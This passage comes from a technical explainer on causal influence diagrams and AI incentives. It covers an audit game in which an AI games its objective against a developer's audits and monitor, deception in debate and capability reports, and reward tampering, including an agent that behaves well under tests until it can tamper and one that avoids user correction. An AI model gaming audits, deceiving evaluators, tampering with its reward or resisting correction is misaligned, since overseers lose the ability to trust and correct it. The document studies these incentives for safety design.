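An agent can respond to a variable that it never observes. A policy responds to X if, for some setting of the exogenous variables, an intervention on X would change the decision with the policy held fixed. There is a response incentive on X if every optimal policy responds to X. Deleting all information links from nonrequisite observations leaves what Everitt, Carey and colleagues call the minimal reduction. The diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

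In the grade example, the minimal reduction keeps the link from high school and drops the link from gender. This leaves a path from race through high school to the prediction, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

A hypothetical example shows how this differs from value of information. Suppose half the applicants attend each of two schools, and 80% of students from the first school and 30% from the second earn a high grade. The program predicts "high" or "low" and scores 1 when it is right. The applicants belong to two racial groups of equal size, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other attend the first school.

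| Does the program know the high school? | Best accuracy | Value of information of race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.75 | 0 | Yes |
| No | 0.55 | 0.10 | No |

A program that is given the school predicts "high" for the first and "low" for the second. Adding race as an input would not make it more accurate, but some applicants would have attended the other school and received a different prediction if they had been of a different race. Without the school, the program predicts "high" for everyone, so its predictions cannot depend on race. But information about race would now improve its accuracy, and the program might get that information from another observation that correlates with race.

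A policy is counterfactually fair if changing a sensitive attribute would not have changed the decision. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this condition if and only if there is a response incentive on the attribute. Under an earlier test by Kusner and colleagues, a directed path from the attribute to the decision shows only that unfairness is possible. Both race and gender have such a path, but only race has one in the minimal reduction. Removing the program's access to high school removes the response incentive on race but lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points in the example above.

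Designers may want a response incentive for other variables, such as a command to shut down. If a diagram admits no response incentive for the command, at least one optimal policy ignores it. Other optimal policies may still respond to it, just as a program could use gender to break the tie when two predictions score equally well.

### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

A variable has value of control if the agent could get more expected utility by choosing both its own policy and how that variable depends on its existing parents. If the recommender could set opinions this way, it would polarise every user it showed a polarising post, and its click rate would rise from 0.7 to 0.8. The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from the variable to a utility node. Gender has no value of control in the grade example, because its only path to accuracy goes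 through an observation that the program can ignore.

A variable can have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it. In the full recommender diagram, the recommender also observes a model of the user's original opinions. Both the original opinions and the model have value of control because the recommender could benefit from different users or a more accurate model, even though its choice of post affects neither.

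An instrumental control incentive also requires that the agent can affect the variable. Let X(d) be the value X would take if the agent chose d. Let U(X(d)) be the utility if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. There is an instrumental control incentive on X, given what the agent observes, if for every optimal policy some decision d makes

E[U(X(d)) | observations] ≠ E[U | observations].

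In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe this as giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. The table shows the four combinations for the recommender.

| Post the user sees | Post that determines the user's opinion | Probability of a click |
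|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 0.5 |
| Neutral | Polarising | 0.5 |
| Polarising | Polarising | 0.7 |
| Polarising | Neutral | 0.4 |

The optimal policy shows the polarising post and earns 0.7. Holding opinion at what the neutral post would have produced lowers this to 0.4, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. The lost 0.3 comes from susceptible users with numbers from 5 to 8, who click only because the post has polarised them.

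A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path from the decision to a utility node passes through X or ends at X. In the recommender's diagram, only opinion and clicks meet this condition. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, which removes the path through the influenced opinion.

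An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on X without choosing its action for the sake of X. Suppose a polarising post got a click from 60% of moderate users instead of 40%. It would then earn 0.75, or 0.6 with opinion held moderate, so the recommender would still have an instrumental control incentive on opinion. But it would show this post even if it could not change opinions, because 0.6 is more than the neutral post earns. With the original 40%, it would switch to the neutral post if it could not change opinions. Definitions of intention aim to capture this difference.

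An agent can also do harm without an instrumental control incentive. If the polarising post got a click from 70% of users whatever their opinion, the recommender would still show it and polarise three quarters of all users. It would have no such incentive on opinion, because opinion would not affect clicks. A longer paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), adds the concept of an impact incentive, which covers the variables an agent will affect, whether intentionally or not.

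### What the tests can and cannot prove

A diagram does not specify the functions and probabilities, so many models are compatible with it. It admits an incentive if at least one of those models has it. A test is sound if no compatible model has an incentive that the test rules out, and complete if some compatible model has any incentive that the test does not rule out. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete for single decisions, so no other test that uses only the graph could correctly rule out more.

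Soundness is the easier half to prove. For example, if no path leads from the decision through X to the utility, either the decision cannot change X or X cannot change the utility. Replacing X with X(d) then makes no difference, regardless of the numerical values in the model.

The completeness proof constructs a model that has the incentive. For value of information, the simplest construction makes X a fair coin and gives the agent a utility of 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The agent's expected utility is 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 if it does not. If the path from X to the utility contains colliders, each collider reveals only whether two random bits differ, so the agent needs X together with these other observations to work out the bit it must match. An earlier attempt at a proof, by Nielsen and Jensen in 1999, showed only that the utility could depend on X, which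 is not enough because information has no value unless it can change the best decision.

These constructed models show that an incentive is possible, but not that it is likely or that a particular system has it. In the grade example, if 60% of students from the second school had earned a high grade instead of 30%, the program would predict "high" for everyone. High school would then have no value of information, and there would be no response incentive on race. The same is true for any figure above 50%.

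The coding agent from earlier shows why this matters for reward hacking. Its diagram has a path from its action to whether the program works, then to whether the tests pass, and finally to the proxy utility. The diagram therefore admits an instrumental control incentive on whether the program works, which the designers want the agent to have. But if a repair succeeds with probability 0.7, the agent special-cases the tests, which then pass with probability 0.95 whether or not the program works, so the agent has no such incentive. If a repair succeeds with probability 0.96, the agent repairs the program. Replacing the repaired program with the broken one that special-casing would have left lowers the expected proxy utility from 0.96 to 0, so the agent has the incentive.

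The designers cannot use the diagram alone to distinguish these cases. But if they removed the direct arrow from the action to the test results, the agent could affect its score only by affecting whether the program works. Everitt, Carey and colleagues acknowledge that their tests for incentives do not measure the incentives' relative strength. The definitions also concern optimal policies, which a trained system may not follow.

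### Several decisions

An analyst can apply these tests to a series of decisions by treating the whole policy as one decision, but Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out that this loses track of which decision has which incentive. The analyst can instead study one decision at a time and hold the rules for the others fixed. However, every concept except response incentives compares the actual environment with a changed one, and the other decision rules might adapt to that change.

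van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, extend the test for value of information to several decisions. They require the diagram to be soluble, a condition also known as sufficient recall. This means there is some ordering of the decisions in which the agent can find the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers all its past observations and decisions meets this condition, and so do some agents that forget.

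The analyst removes nonrequisite information links one at a time until none are left, since removing one link can make another nonrequisite. The order of removal does not affect the result. Nilsson and Lauritzen proposed this procedure in 2000 and proved it sound. Van Merwijk and colleagues proved it complete for links from chance nodes, meaning that every such link that remains carries valuable information in some compatible model.

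The proof is harder for multiple decisions than for one because a later decision can make an earlier one's information unnecessary. Suppose two successive decisions both observe a coin, and the utility is 1 if the second matches it. The first decision does not need to observe the coin. The proof therefore adds a task that depends on both decisions. The first decision determines which of two random bits the second can see. The second then names a bit and states its value, earning one point if the value is right and another if the named bit's position, 0 or 1, matches the coin. Both points are guaranteed only if the first decision reveals the bit whose position matches the coin. If the first decision cannot observe the coin, the best expected utility falls from 2 to 1.75.

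The theorem does not cover links from earlier decisions. Remembering a past choice may be worthless, because the agent could have planned that choice in advance. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) studies diagrams without sufficient recall, in which such a memory can be valuable. In one of them, the agent observes a coin before its first decision and observes only that decision before its second. The utility is 1 if the second decision matches the coin. The agent can always match the coin by using its first decision as a message to itself. Without the link between the decisions, it succeeds half the time. Existing tests could not determine whether this link might be valuable.

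In 2020, Lee and Bareinboim published a more powerful test that can identify useless observations in such diagrams when several conditions hold. Carey and colleagues prove that one of these conditions is necessary for a wide class of diagrams. If this condition fails for every observation, and the simpler single-decision tests rule none of them out, then each observation is valuable in some compatible model. It is not known whether the other conditions are also necessary, so for an agent with imperfect memory, an analyst may fail to rule out an incentive that the diagram excludes.

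### Why data alone are not enough

Under the weaker causal convention of earlier work on influence diagrams, two diagrams of the same situation can imply different incentives. In the recommender example, suppose every polarising post polarised its user and every neutral post left its user moderate. Polarising posts get clicks 70% of the time and neutral posts 50%. Users may click more on polarising posts because their opinions have changed, or because the posts are more attractive and opinion has no effect. Both explanations predict the same data under every policy the recommender could follow. Only the first implies an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because under it, holding opinion moderate would lower the click rate on polarising posts from 70% to 50%.

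An experiment that changed users' opinions without changing the posts would distinguish the two explanations. An appendix to *Agent Incentives*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, gives abstract examples of such pairs for response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives. Value of information is an exception, because d-separation gives the right answer even if the arrows represent only statistical dependence.

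*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) studies people who change their behaviour to get a better classification. Such a change improves the outcome of interest only if it affects one of the outcome's causes. The paper proves a related result, that anyone who could design a sequence of classifiers that each encourage real improvement could also discover the causal graph. Everitt, Fox and colleagues cite this work when they argue that most incentives cannot be inferred without a causal model, but they say further work is needed to establish which kinds of incentive it applies to. The pairs of diagrams show that observing a system's behaviour is not always enough to infer its incentives, but they do not show how much causal knowledge each kind of incentive requires.

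### Does the answer depend on what the modeller draws?

The modeller's choice of variables limits which incentives the tests can find, because they give results only for variables in the diagram. If the recommender's diagram contained only posts and clicks, no test could find an incentive to change opinions. But the diagram would not rule out that incentive, because its single arrow from posts to clicks stands for every way a post can affect clicks, including through opinion. A modeller therefore has to include every variable whose manipulation would matter.

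A missing arrow is more dangerous because it is a substantive claim about the world. The grade-prediction program has no response incentive on gender only because the example assumes that gender does not affect grades. If it did, for example through biased marking, observing gender would be useful and the incentive would appear. An unmodelled common cause of two variables can also invalidate the results, because the exogenous variables must be independent.

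When testing for instrumental control incentives, a modeller who is unsure about an arrow can include it. An extra arrow may create a path from the decision through a variable to the utility, but it cannot remove one. The test then rules out fewer incentives. Information links need more care in the other tests, since giving the grade predictor access to high school removed race's value of information.

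Designers often know which arrows to draw because they built the system and chose its objective. As Everitt, Ortega and colleagues note, different algorithms and training methods can lead to different diagrams, so the modeller must draw the system as it will be trained and used. For example, the test rules out an instrumental control incentive on the reward parameter in the standard diagram of a Markov decision process, but this conclusion does not apply to an agent that can edit the file that stores its reward function.

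## How are AI systems and the people around them modelled as separate agents?

In the diagrams so far, only one agent makes decisions. The users who click on a recommender's posts and the tests that score a coding agent are chance nodes with fixed probabilities. This is a poor model of a developer who decides how closely to check an AI system's work. The best level of checking depends on how often the system cheats, and the system's best behaviour depends in turn on how closely it is checked.

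Daphne Koller and Brian Milch developed the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) in the early 2000s to model decisions by several agents. It is an influence diagram in which each decision node and utility node belongs to one agent, usually shown by the node's colour. Each agent has a policy for its own decisions, and a policy profile is a list of one policy per agent. Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own utility nodes only.

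Each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy profile in which no agent could increase its expected utility by changing only its own policy. According to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023), a MAID has at least one equilibrium if every agent has sufficient recall, which van Merwijk and colleagues also required for their test of value of information. Without sufficient recall, there may be no equilibrium unless each agent can coordinate its random choices across several decisions.

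### An audit game

Suppose an AI system can work honestly or game its objective, and its developer can audit the work or accept it. The AI's payoff is 1 for honest work, 3 for undetected gaming and −1 for detected gaming. The developer loses 1 by auditing, which always detects gaming, and loses 5 if gaming goes undetected. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own.

The diagram has two decision nodes, two utility nodes and no information links. Each decision has an arrow into both utilities. The table lists the AI's utility first and the developer's second.

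| | Developer audits | Developer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| AI works honestly | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| AI games the objective | −1, −1 | 3, −5 |

No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the developer never audits, the AI does best by gaming. If the AI games, the developer prefers to audit. If the developer audits, the AI does better by working honestly, but then the audits waste money. In equilibrium, both must therefore choose at random, which an agent will do only if its two options have the same expected utility.

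If the developer audits with probability a, gaming gives the AI

−1 × a + 3 × (1 − a) = 3 − 4a.

If the developer audits with probability a, the AI's expected utility from gaming equals the 1 it earns from honest work when a = 0.5. If the AI games with probability g, the developer's expected utility from accepting the work without an audit is −5g, which equals the −1 it gets from auditing when g = 0.2. In the only equilibrium, the developer therefore audits half the time and the AI games a fifth of the time, so one task in ten contains undetected gaming. The AI's expected utility is 1 and the developer's is −1.

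The developer's costs alone determine how often the AI games its tasks, and the AI's payoffs alone determine how often the developer audits, because each agent is assumed to adapt fully to the other. But if a trained model with fixed parameters games 30% of its tasks, the developer should audit all of them, because accepting the work unaudited would cost 1.5 on average.

### Strategic relevance and subgames

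Koller and Milch also showed how to tell from the arrows which decisions an analyst has to solve together. One decision rule is strategically relevant to another if changing the first can make an optimal choice of the second suboptimal. To test whether the developer's rule is relevant to the AI's decision, an analyst represents the rule as a new parent of the developer's decision. The rule is relevant if the AI's decision and observations do not d-separate this new parent from the AI's utilities downstream of that decision.

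In the audit game, an open path leads from the new parent through the developer's decision to the AI's utility. The same is true with the roles reversed, so each agent's decision rule is relevant to the other's, and the analyst has to solve for both at once.

Now suppose the developer has a monitor that shows whether the AI gamed the task, and sees the result before deciding whether to audit. This adds an information link from the AI's decision to the developer's. Every path from the AI's rule to the developer's utility goes through a choice that the developer observes, so the AI's rule is no longer relevant to the developer. The developer should audit gamed work and accept honest work, however common gaming is. The developer's rule is still relevant to the AI, which now gets −1 from gaming and 1 from honest work, so the AI always works honestly and the developer never audits.

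The developer's decision in this version is part of a subgame, a part of the game that an analyst can solve without knowing the decision rules outside it. Subgames help rule out implausible equilibria. Hammond and colleagues give an example with two warehouse robots. The first fulfils orders either quickly, which may break things, or slowly. The second sees this choice and decides whether to patrol, which lets it repair breakages but may obstruct the first robot.

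In one Nash equilibrium, the first robot moves quickly and the second patrols regardless of what the first does. If the first robot moved slowly, the second would earn 5 by patrolling and 6 by staying put. The second robot's policy is still part of an equilibrium because the first robot never moves slowly. Game theorists call this a non-credible threat. A subgame perfect equilibrium excludes it by requiring every agent to respond optimally in every subgame, including those the policy profile never reaches.

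### Comparison with a game tree

The traditional way to represent such games is an extensive-form game, a decision tree in which the choices belong to several agents. Two points in the tree belong to the same information set if the agent choosing there cannot tell them apart. A tree for the audit game might start with the AI's choice, followed by the developer's choice at two points in one information set. The tree has to put one choice first, even though neither agent observes the other's choice.

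Hammond and colleagues give procedures for converting between game trees and multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), and prove that these conversions preserve Nash equilibria. A MAID never needs more space than the tree if its probability tables are stored efficiently, and it can be exponentially smaller. However, a tree may be clearer when some sequences of play end early, or when the direction of dependence between two variables changes with the circumstances.

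The diagram can also reveal subgames that the tree does not show. In another example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees only whether the worker went. If the firm cares about the degree but not the worker's temperament, the decision whether to hire someone with a degree can be analysed on its own. In the tree, the hiring system's information sets contain both hard-working and lazy workers, so no smaller tree can be separated from the rest. In the MAID, the hiring decision is a subgame because no arrow runs from temperament to the firm's utility.

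### What causal games add

As in an ordinary influence diagram, the arrows between chance nodes in a MAID need not be causal. Hammond and colleagues define a causal game as a MAID whose arrows correctly predict the effects of interventions under every policy profile. A structural causal game also has a function and an exogenous variable for each node, as in a SCIM, so researchers can use it to answer counterfactual questions.

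Interventions are more complicated in a game because other agents may respond to them. Suppose the firm in the hiring example does care about temperament, and workers are equally likely to be hard-working or lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard worker 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one. There are three types of equilibrium:

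- Nobody goes to university and everyone gets a job, so the worker's expected utility is 5.
- Hard workers go half the time and lazy workers never go, with an expected utility of 4.
- Everyone goes to university and gets a job, with an expected utility of 3.5.

If someone forces the worker to go to university without the firm knowing, the hiring system keeps its existing rule. The worker's expected utility is then between −1.5 and 3.5, depending on the equilibrium. It is lowest when nobody normally goes and the system would reject anyone who did. Hammond and colleagues call the forced attendance a post-policy intervention because it happens after the agents have chosen their policies.

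A pre-policy intervention is one that the agents know about when they choose. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows this. A degree is then not evidence of hard work, so the firm does best to hire everyone, and the worker's expected utility is 4.25. Mechanism nodes, which represent the agents' decision rules within the diagram, let an analyst handle both kinds of intervention in the same way.

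Hammond and colleagues apply this to a proposal by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority to stop home insurers charging new and existing customers different prices. Their simplified model has two insurers, and 72% of customers are willing to switch. Before the ban, insurers charge new customers £206 and existing ones £244. After the ban, one insurer charges everyone £288 and the other charges everyone £250, because both would rather profit from customers who never switch than compete for those who do. The average customer is about £29 worse off, contrary to the regulator's prediction. If the regulator also eliminated the cost of switching, both insurers would charge £224 and customers would gain £20.

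Other agents' reactions can also make information harmful. For a single agent, the value of information is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. In a game, it can be negative if the others know that the agent has the information. For example, nobody will bet on a coin toss against someone who is known to have seen the result.

A further problem with counterfactuals is that when agents choose at random, their behaviour does not determine what they would have done in a different situation. Imagine a developer who receives either a short or a long report and audits it with probability one half in either case. The developer might toss one coin and use the result for whichever report arrives, or toss a separate coin for each kind. Suppose the developer audited a short report. Under the first method, they would certainly have audited a long one in its place, but under the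 second they would have done so only half the time. Both methods produce the same behaviour, so observation cannot show which one the developer used. Hammond and colleagues therefore assume separate random choices by default.

An analyst also needs to know every agent's utilities, which are often hard to find out. Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) report in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* that practical applications of causal game theory remain limited despite progress in theory. They say this is partly because the models are hard to understand and implement.

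### Debate between two AI systems

Some proposals for safe AI involve several agents by design. In AI safety via debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question and a person decides which is more convincing. The aim is to get useful answers to questions that people cannot check directly, such as which climate policy will work best over the next century.

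Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represent debate between AI systems as a multi-agent diagram. The user's question and judgement are chance nodes, and each system's statements are its decision nodes. The question and the statements influence the judgement, which has an arrow into each system's utility node. The system that convinces the user gets the reward.

The diagram shows that the systems can be rewarded without anyone waiting a century to see whether the advice was good, and that each system has an opponent with a reason to expose its mistakes. But it has no node for whether an answer is true. The reward depends only on the user's judgement, so true answers win only if the user favours them, and the diagram does not show whether the user will. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the winning answer is not guaranteed to be correct.

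A simple calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the judge. Suppose both systems know the true answer and choose at the same time whether to defend it or a false one. If only one defends the true answer, the judge chooses that answer with probability t. If both defend the true answer or both defend a false one, each wins half the time.

A system that defends the truth wins with probability 0.5 against a truthful opponent and t against an untruthful one. If it defends a falsehood, these probabilities are 1 − t and 0.5. When t is 0.6, defending the truth is better whatever the opponent does, so both systems always do so, even though the judge is right only 60% of the time when they disagree. When t is 0.4, both always defend falsehoods, although the diagram is the same.

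Debate works in this model as long as the judge is at least slightly better than chance on every kind of question that the systems can recognise. A judge who is right 80% of the time on most questions but 40% of the time on a few would still receive false answers to those few. The model also assumes that both systems know the truth and can always find their best strategy. If neither knows the answer, competition between them may not reveal it.

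### Intention and deception

A debater who wins with a false answer may be deceiving the judge or may be mistaken. To distinguish these cases, researchers have tried to define intention and deception within causal games.

According to *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome was sufficient reason to choose its policy over some alternative. The agent intended the outcome if it would be willing to switch to the alternative policy were the outcome guaranteed to happen anyway.

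The paper illustrates this with a defender who is either strong or weak. An attacker cannot see which, but sees whether the defender stands firm or retreats, and then decides whether to attack. The defender is rarely weak, so the defender's best policy is to always stand firm, and the attacker attacks only after a retreat.

Suppose the defender is weak with probability 0.1. Avoiding an attack gives the defender a utility of 2, but standing firm reduces a weak defender's utility by 1. Always standing firm therefore has an expected utility of 1.9. The honest policy, standing firm when strong and retreating when weak, has an expected utility of 1.8 because the attacker attacks after a retreat. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the honest policy would have a utility of 2 and the defender would prefer it. The defender therefore intentionally causes the attacker to hold back.

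Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues built on this in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). They define belief by how an agent acts. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

- The first agent intentionally causes the second to act as it does.
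- The second agent believes the statement, and the statement is false.
- The first agent does not believe that the statement is true.

A weak defender who stands firm meets all three conditions for the statement "the defender is strong". A debater that sincerely defends a wrong answer does not meet all three, because it believes the answer.

Ward and colleagues also give graphical criteria for deception and test their approach on reinforcement learning agents and language models. In the language model experiments, the models' goal was to be evaluated as truthful, which is a proxy for being truthful. They report that the criteria can be used to reduce deception in both. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) develops the definition of intention and connects it with a behavioural test for language models. For example, a researcher could state in the prompt that an outcome is already guaranteed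 and see whether the model still makes the same choice.

Because these definitions refer only to behaviour, researchers can use them without knowing how a system works internally. Critics can object that the definitions leave out what people usually mean by intention and belief. The definitions are also difficult to apply to trained systems. Suppose a language model learned during training that a misleading answer gets high ratings, and now gives that answer out of habit. It might keep doing so when told that a high rating is guaranteed, and would then appear not to intend to get one. If researchers retrained it with guaranteed ratings, it might stop. The result of the test therefore depends on whether the "agent" is the finished model or the model together with its training process.

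The definition of belief can also count someone as deceived when their probabilities are correct. The attacker knows that the defender always stands firm and correctly assigns a 10% chance that the defender is weak, so holding back is the right decision. If the defender turns out to be weak, the definition still counts the attacker as believing that the defender is strong, because the attacker holds back, just as it would if it knew the defender was strong.

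On this reading of the test for intention, the recommender from earlier intends to get clicks but, surprisingly, does not intend to polarise anyone, even though it would not show the polarising post without that effect. The polarising post earned it 0.7, compared with 0.5 for a neutral one. If the user's opinion were guaranteed to become whatever the polarising post would make it, the neutral post would still earn only 0.5, so the recommender would not switch. Polarised opinions are valuable to it only in combination with polarising posts, so they are not a sufficient reason on their own.

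### Agents with different beliefs about the game

A MAID assumes that all the agents know which game they are playing, know that the others know it, and so on. This assumption is often unrealistic when people test AI systems. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) gives the example of a person testing an AI system for honesty while the system thinks the test is for dangerous capabilities.

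The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capability as high or low, and the person then decides whether to deploy it. The system's payoff is 1 if it is deployed and −1 if not. The person's payoff is 1 for deploying an honest system, −5 for deploying a dishonest one and 0 for not deploying. In reality, the person already knows the system's capability and deploys it only if the report is true, so the system's best policy is to tell the truth.

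The system, however, believes that the person sees only its report and wants to deploy systems with low capability. In the game the system believes it is playing, there is an equilibrium in which it always reports low capability and the person deploys it whenever it does so. If the system follows this policy in the real game, it lies whenever its capability is high, and the person sees the lie and refuses to deploy it. Its expected utility is 0.8, compared with 1 for telling the truth. This combination of policies is not an equilibrium of either game, so an analyst who looked only at the equilibria of a single diagram would not predict it.

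Foxabbott and colleagues represent the situation with a set of subjective MAIDs. Each consists of a diagram and every agent's beliefs about which subjective MAID is correct. Because those beliefs refer to other members of the set, the model can include beliefs about beliefs to any depth. Agents must know their own beliefs, but these need not be accurate or consistent with anyone else's. Bayesian games, the standard way to model such uncertainty, usually require all agents to start from the same probability distribution.

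Nash equilibria still exist in the new model, but Foxabbott and colleagues argue that they are often unrealistic because they conflict with the assumption that each agent knows the others are rational. The researchers propose limiting the depth of the agents' beliefs about each other. An analyst first finds the best response at the deepest level, such as what the system thinks the person thinks the system will do. The analyst then works upwards, with each agent responding to the policy it expects from the others, until every agent in the real game has a policy.

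### Building larger models from parts

Many AI systems consist of several components that pass information to one another. In Eric Drexler's proposal for comprehensive AI services, for instance, one service might model the world, another make plans and a third choose between those plans. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues draw each service as an agent with its own decision and utility, and let services use one another's outputs as inputs. They note, however, that the system as a whole does not naturally fit the description of an agent.

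Ideally, an analyst could model each component separately and then join the models. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) develops a version of the SCIM for this purpose. The analyst can leave some variables open, with no probabilities or function, so that another model can supply their values. The framework can also limit an agent's options based on earlier events.

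The first example is a consumer who divides spending between two periods, which are connected only by the amount saved in the first. An analyst can therefore start by solving the second period for each possible amount of savings. This gives the value of entering that period with each amount, which the analyst then uses to solve the first period. This is easier than optimising both decisions together.

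Benthall and Lujan also define a repeating version that models how an agent forms its memories. Standard models of decisions under partial information assume that the agent updates its beliefs rationally, but in this version memory can be limited or require resources. This could suit AI systems that have to decide what to remember from a long task. The framework so far covers only a single agent. Benthall and Lujan leave to future work its extension to several agents and methods for learning their equilibrium strategies.

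## When does an agent gain by changing its own reward function, and which designs remove that gain?

In the standard diagram of a Markov decision process, the reward function is fixed. In practice, it is a program or a trained model on a computer, and an agent may find a way to alter it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this reward function tampering. The term covers rewriting the program, often called wireheading, and interfering with the feedback that trains it. It excludes falsifying the function's inputs, which the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists separately.

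Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score. Similarly, in experiments in 1954, rats that could stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains by pressing a button did so until they forgot to eat and sleep.

### A reward function that actions can alter

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues model tampering by distinguishing the intended reward parameter, Θ*, from the parameter implemented at each step, Θₜ. The agent observes the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ), while the designers care about R(Sₜ; Θ*). The next implemented parameter, Θₜ₊₁, depends on the current one, Θ*, the state and the agent's action. Its probability table therefore covers both tampering by the agent and legitimate updates by the user.

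The diagram now has two kinds of path from an action to a later reward. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ represents changing the world, which is how the designers want the agent to earn reward. The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ represents changing the function that scores the world. Because of the second path, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on Θ₂. The agent may therefore gain by tampering with the function, but it would gain nothing if, for example, the implemented function already gave every state the maximum reward.

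An agent can also influence Θₜ in ways the designers want, for example by asking the user for a correction. The definition of tampering therefore refers to conditions under which the user expects the implemented function to match the intended one, at least eventually. An agent tampers if it influences the implemented function by making one of these conditions fail. An ordinary Markov decision process neither identifies part of the world as a reward function nor specifies such conditions, so the designers have to do both.

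The running example is a new version of the grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. It contains one diamond, two rocks, a goal area, a user and two tiles that hold the reward parameters. At each step the observed reward is

Rₜ = Θ(diamond) × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ(rock) × (rocks in the goal area).

Each parameter is +1 or −1 and changes sign when the agent steps on its tile. The user wants diamonds, but the parameters start at +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user corrects both. The shortest path from the agent's starting cell to the rocks and the diamond crosses this tile, and going round it takes two extra steps. The conditions are that the agent neither walks round the user nor steps on the parameter tiles.

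A standard reinforcement learning agent, which maximises the total reward it observes, sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything. It can set them this way by letting the user correct the parameters and then stepping once on the rock tile. If the goal area has room for all three objects, the agent observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1. If it had collected only the diamond, the observed and intended rewards would both have been 1.

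*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that tampering is the rational choice for any agent that maximises its total future reward. Such an agent would need to stop people from switching it off or undoing the change, so it would have reasons to preserve itself, acquire power and deceive. Until it could tamper safely, it might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion.

An agent that would gain by tampering with its reward can sometimes gain more by waiting. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps left. Honest work yields a reward of 1 per step, successful tampering yields 100 per step, and a failed attempt ends all reward. If an attempt now has a 5% chance of success, its expected reward is 0.05 × 100 × 1,000 = 5,000, compared with 1,000 for honest work. But if 500 steps of honest work would raise the chance to 50%, the expected reward from waiting is 500 + 0.5 × 100 ×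 500 = 25,500. The agent would therefore behave well for the first 500 steps, and tests during that time would find nothing wrong. The argument assumes a system that plans over a long period and values reward for its own sake, and training on a reward does not necessarily produce such a system.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in his work on "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The agent judges its plans by the reward function it has when it plans. At step k, a standard agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over later steps, while this agent maximises the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. The agent would still benefit if Θₖ were different, but its action cannot affect Θₖ, which is already fixed when it acts.

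In the usual framework, a reinforcement learning agent receives rewards only for what actually happens, but a current-RF agent must be able to query the reward function to find out what reward it would give to a state that has not occurred.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tried this in an earlier version of the grid, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. A word on the board determined which kind of object earned reward, and the agent could push the word to change the rule. At first diamonds earned reward, but there were more rocks. A standard agent quickly learned to change the rule and collect rocks. It earned more reward than the current-RF agent but collected far fewer diamonds.

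The current-RF agent in this experiment learned two value functions, one for the future number of diamonds in the goal area and one for the future number of rocks. At each step it maximised whichever the current rule favoured. If it pushed the word by accident, it would switch to rocks. The reward function was right from the start, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would let a user correct a wrong one.

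Correction can change the agent's objective from one step to the next. The agent may spend time moving rocks into the goal area and then, after an update, spend more time removing them to make room for diamonds. This behaviour is time-inconsistent, and an agent can either plan for it or ignore it.

A time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) agent predicts how changes to its reward function will affect its later actions. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues draw it as a multi-agent diagram in which the agent at each step is a separate player with its own utility. One path runs from the first player's action A₁ through the next reward function Θ₂ to the next player's action A₂, then to the state S₃ and the reward that the current reward function Θ₁ assigns to it. The present agent can therefore gain by controlling which reward function its successor follows. Under three assumptions, the agent's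 only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it.

In the grid, this agent starts with a reward function that favors rocks. If it walks over the user's tile, its later selves will collect the diamond, which is worth −1 per step under its current reward function. If it goes around the user, they will collect both rocks, worth 2 per step. It therefore takes the longer route, avoids the parameter tiles and gathers rocks, which yields an intended reward of −2 per step. The agent has tampered by avoiding the correction, although it has not inflated its reward, and the user is worse off than with the standard agent.

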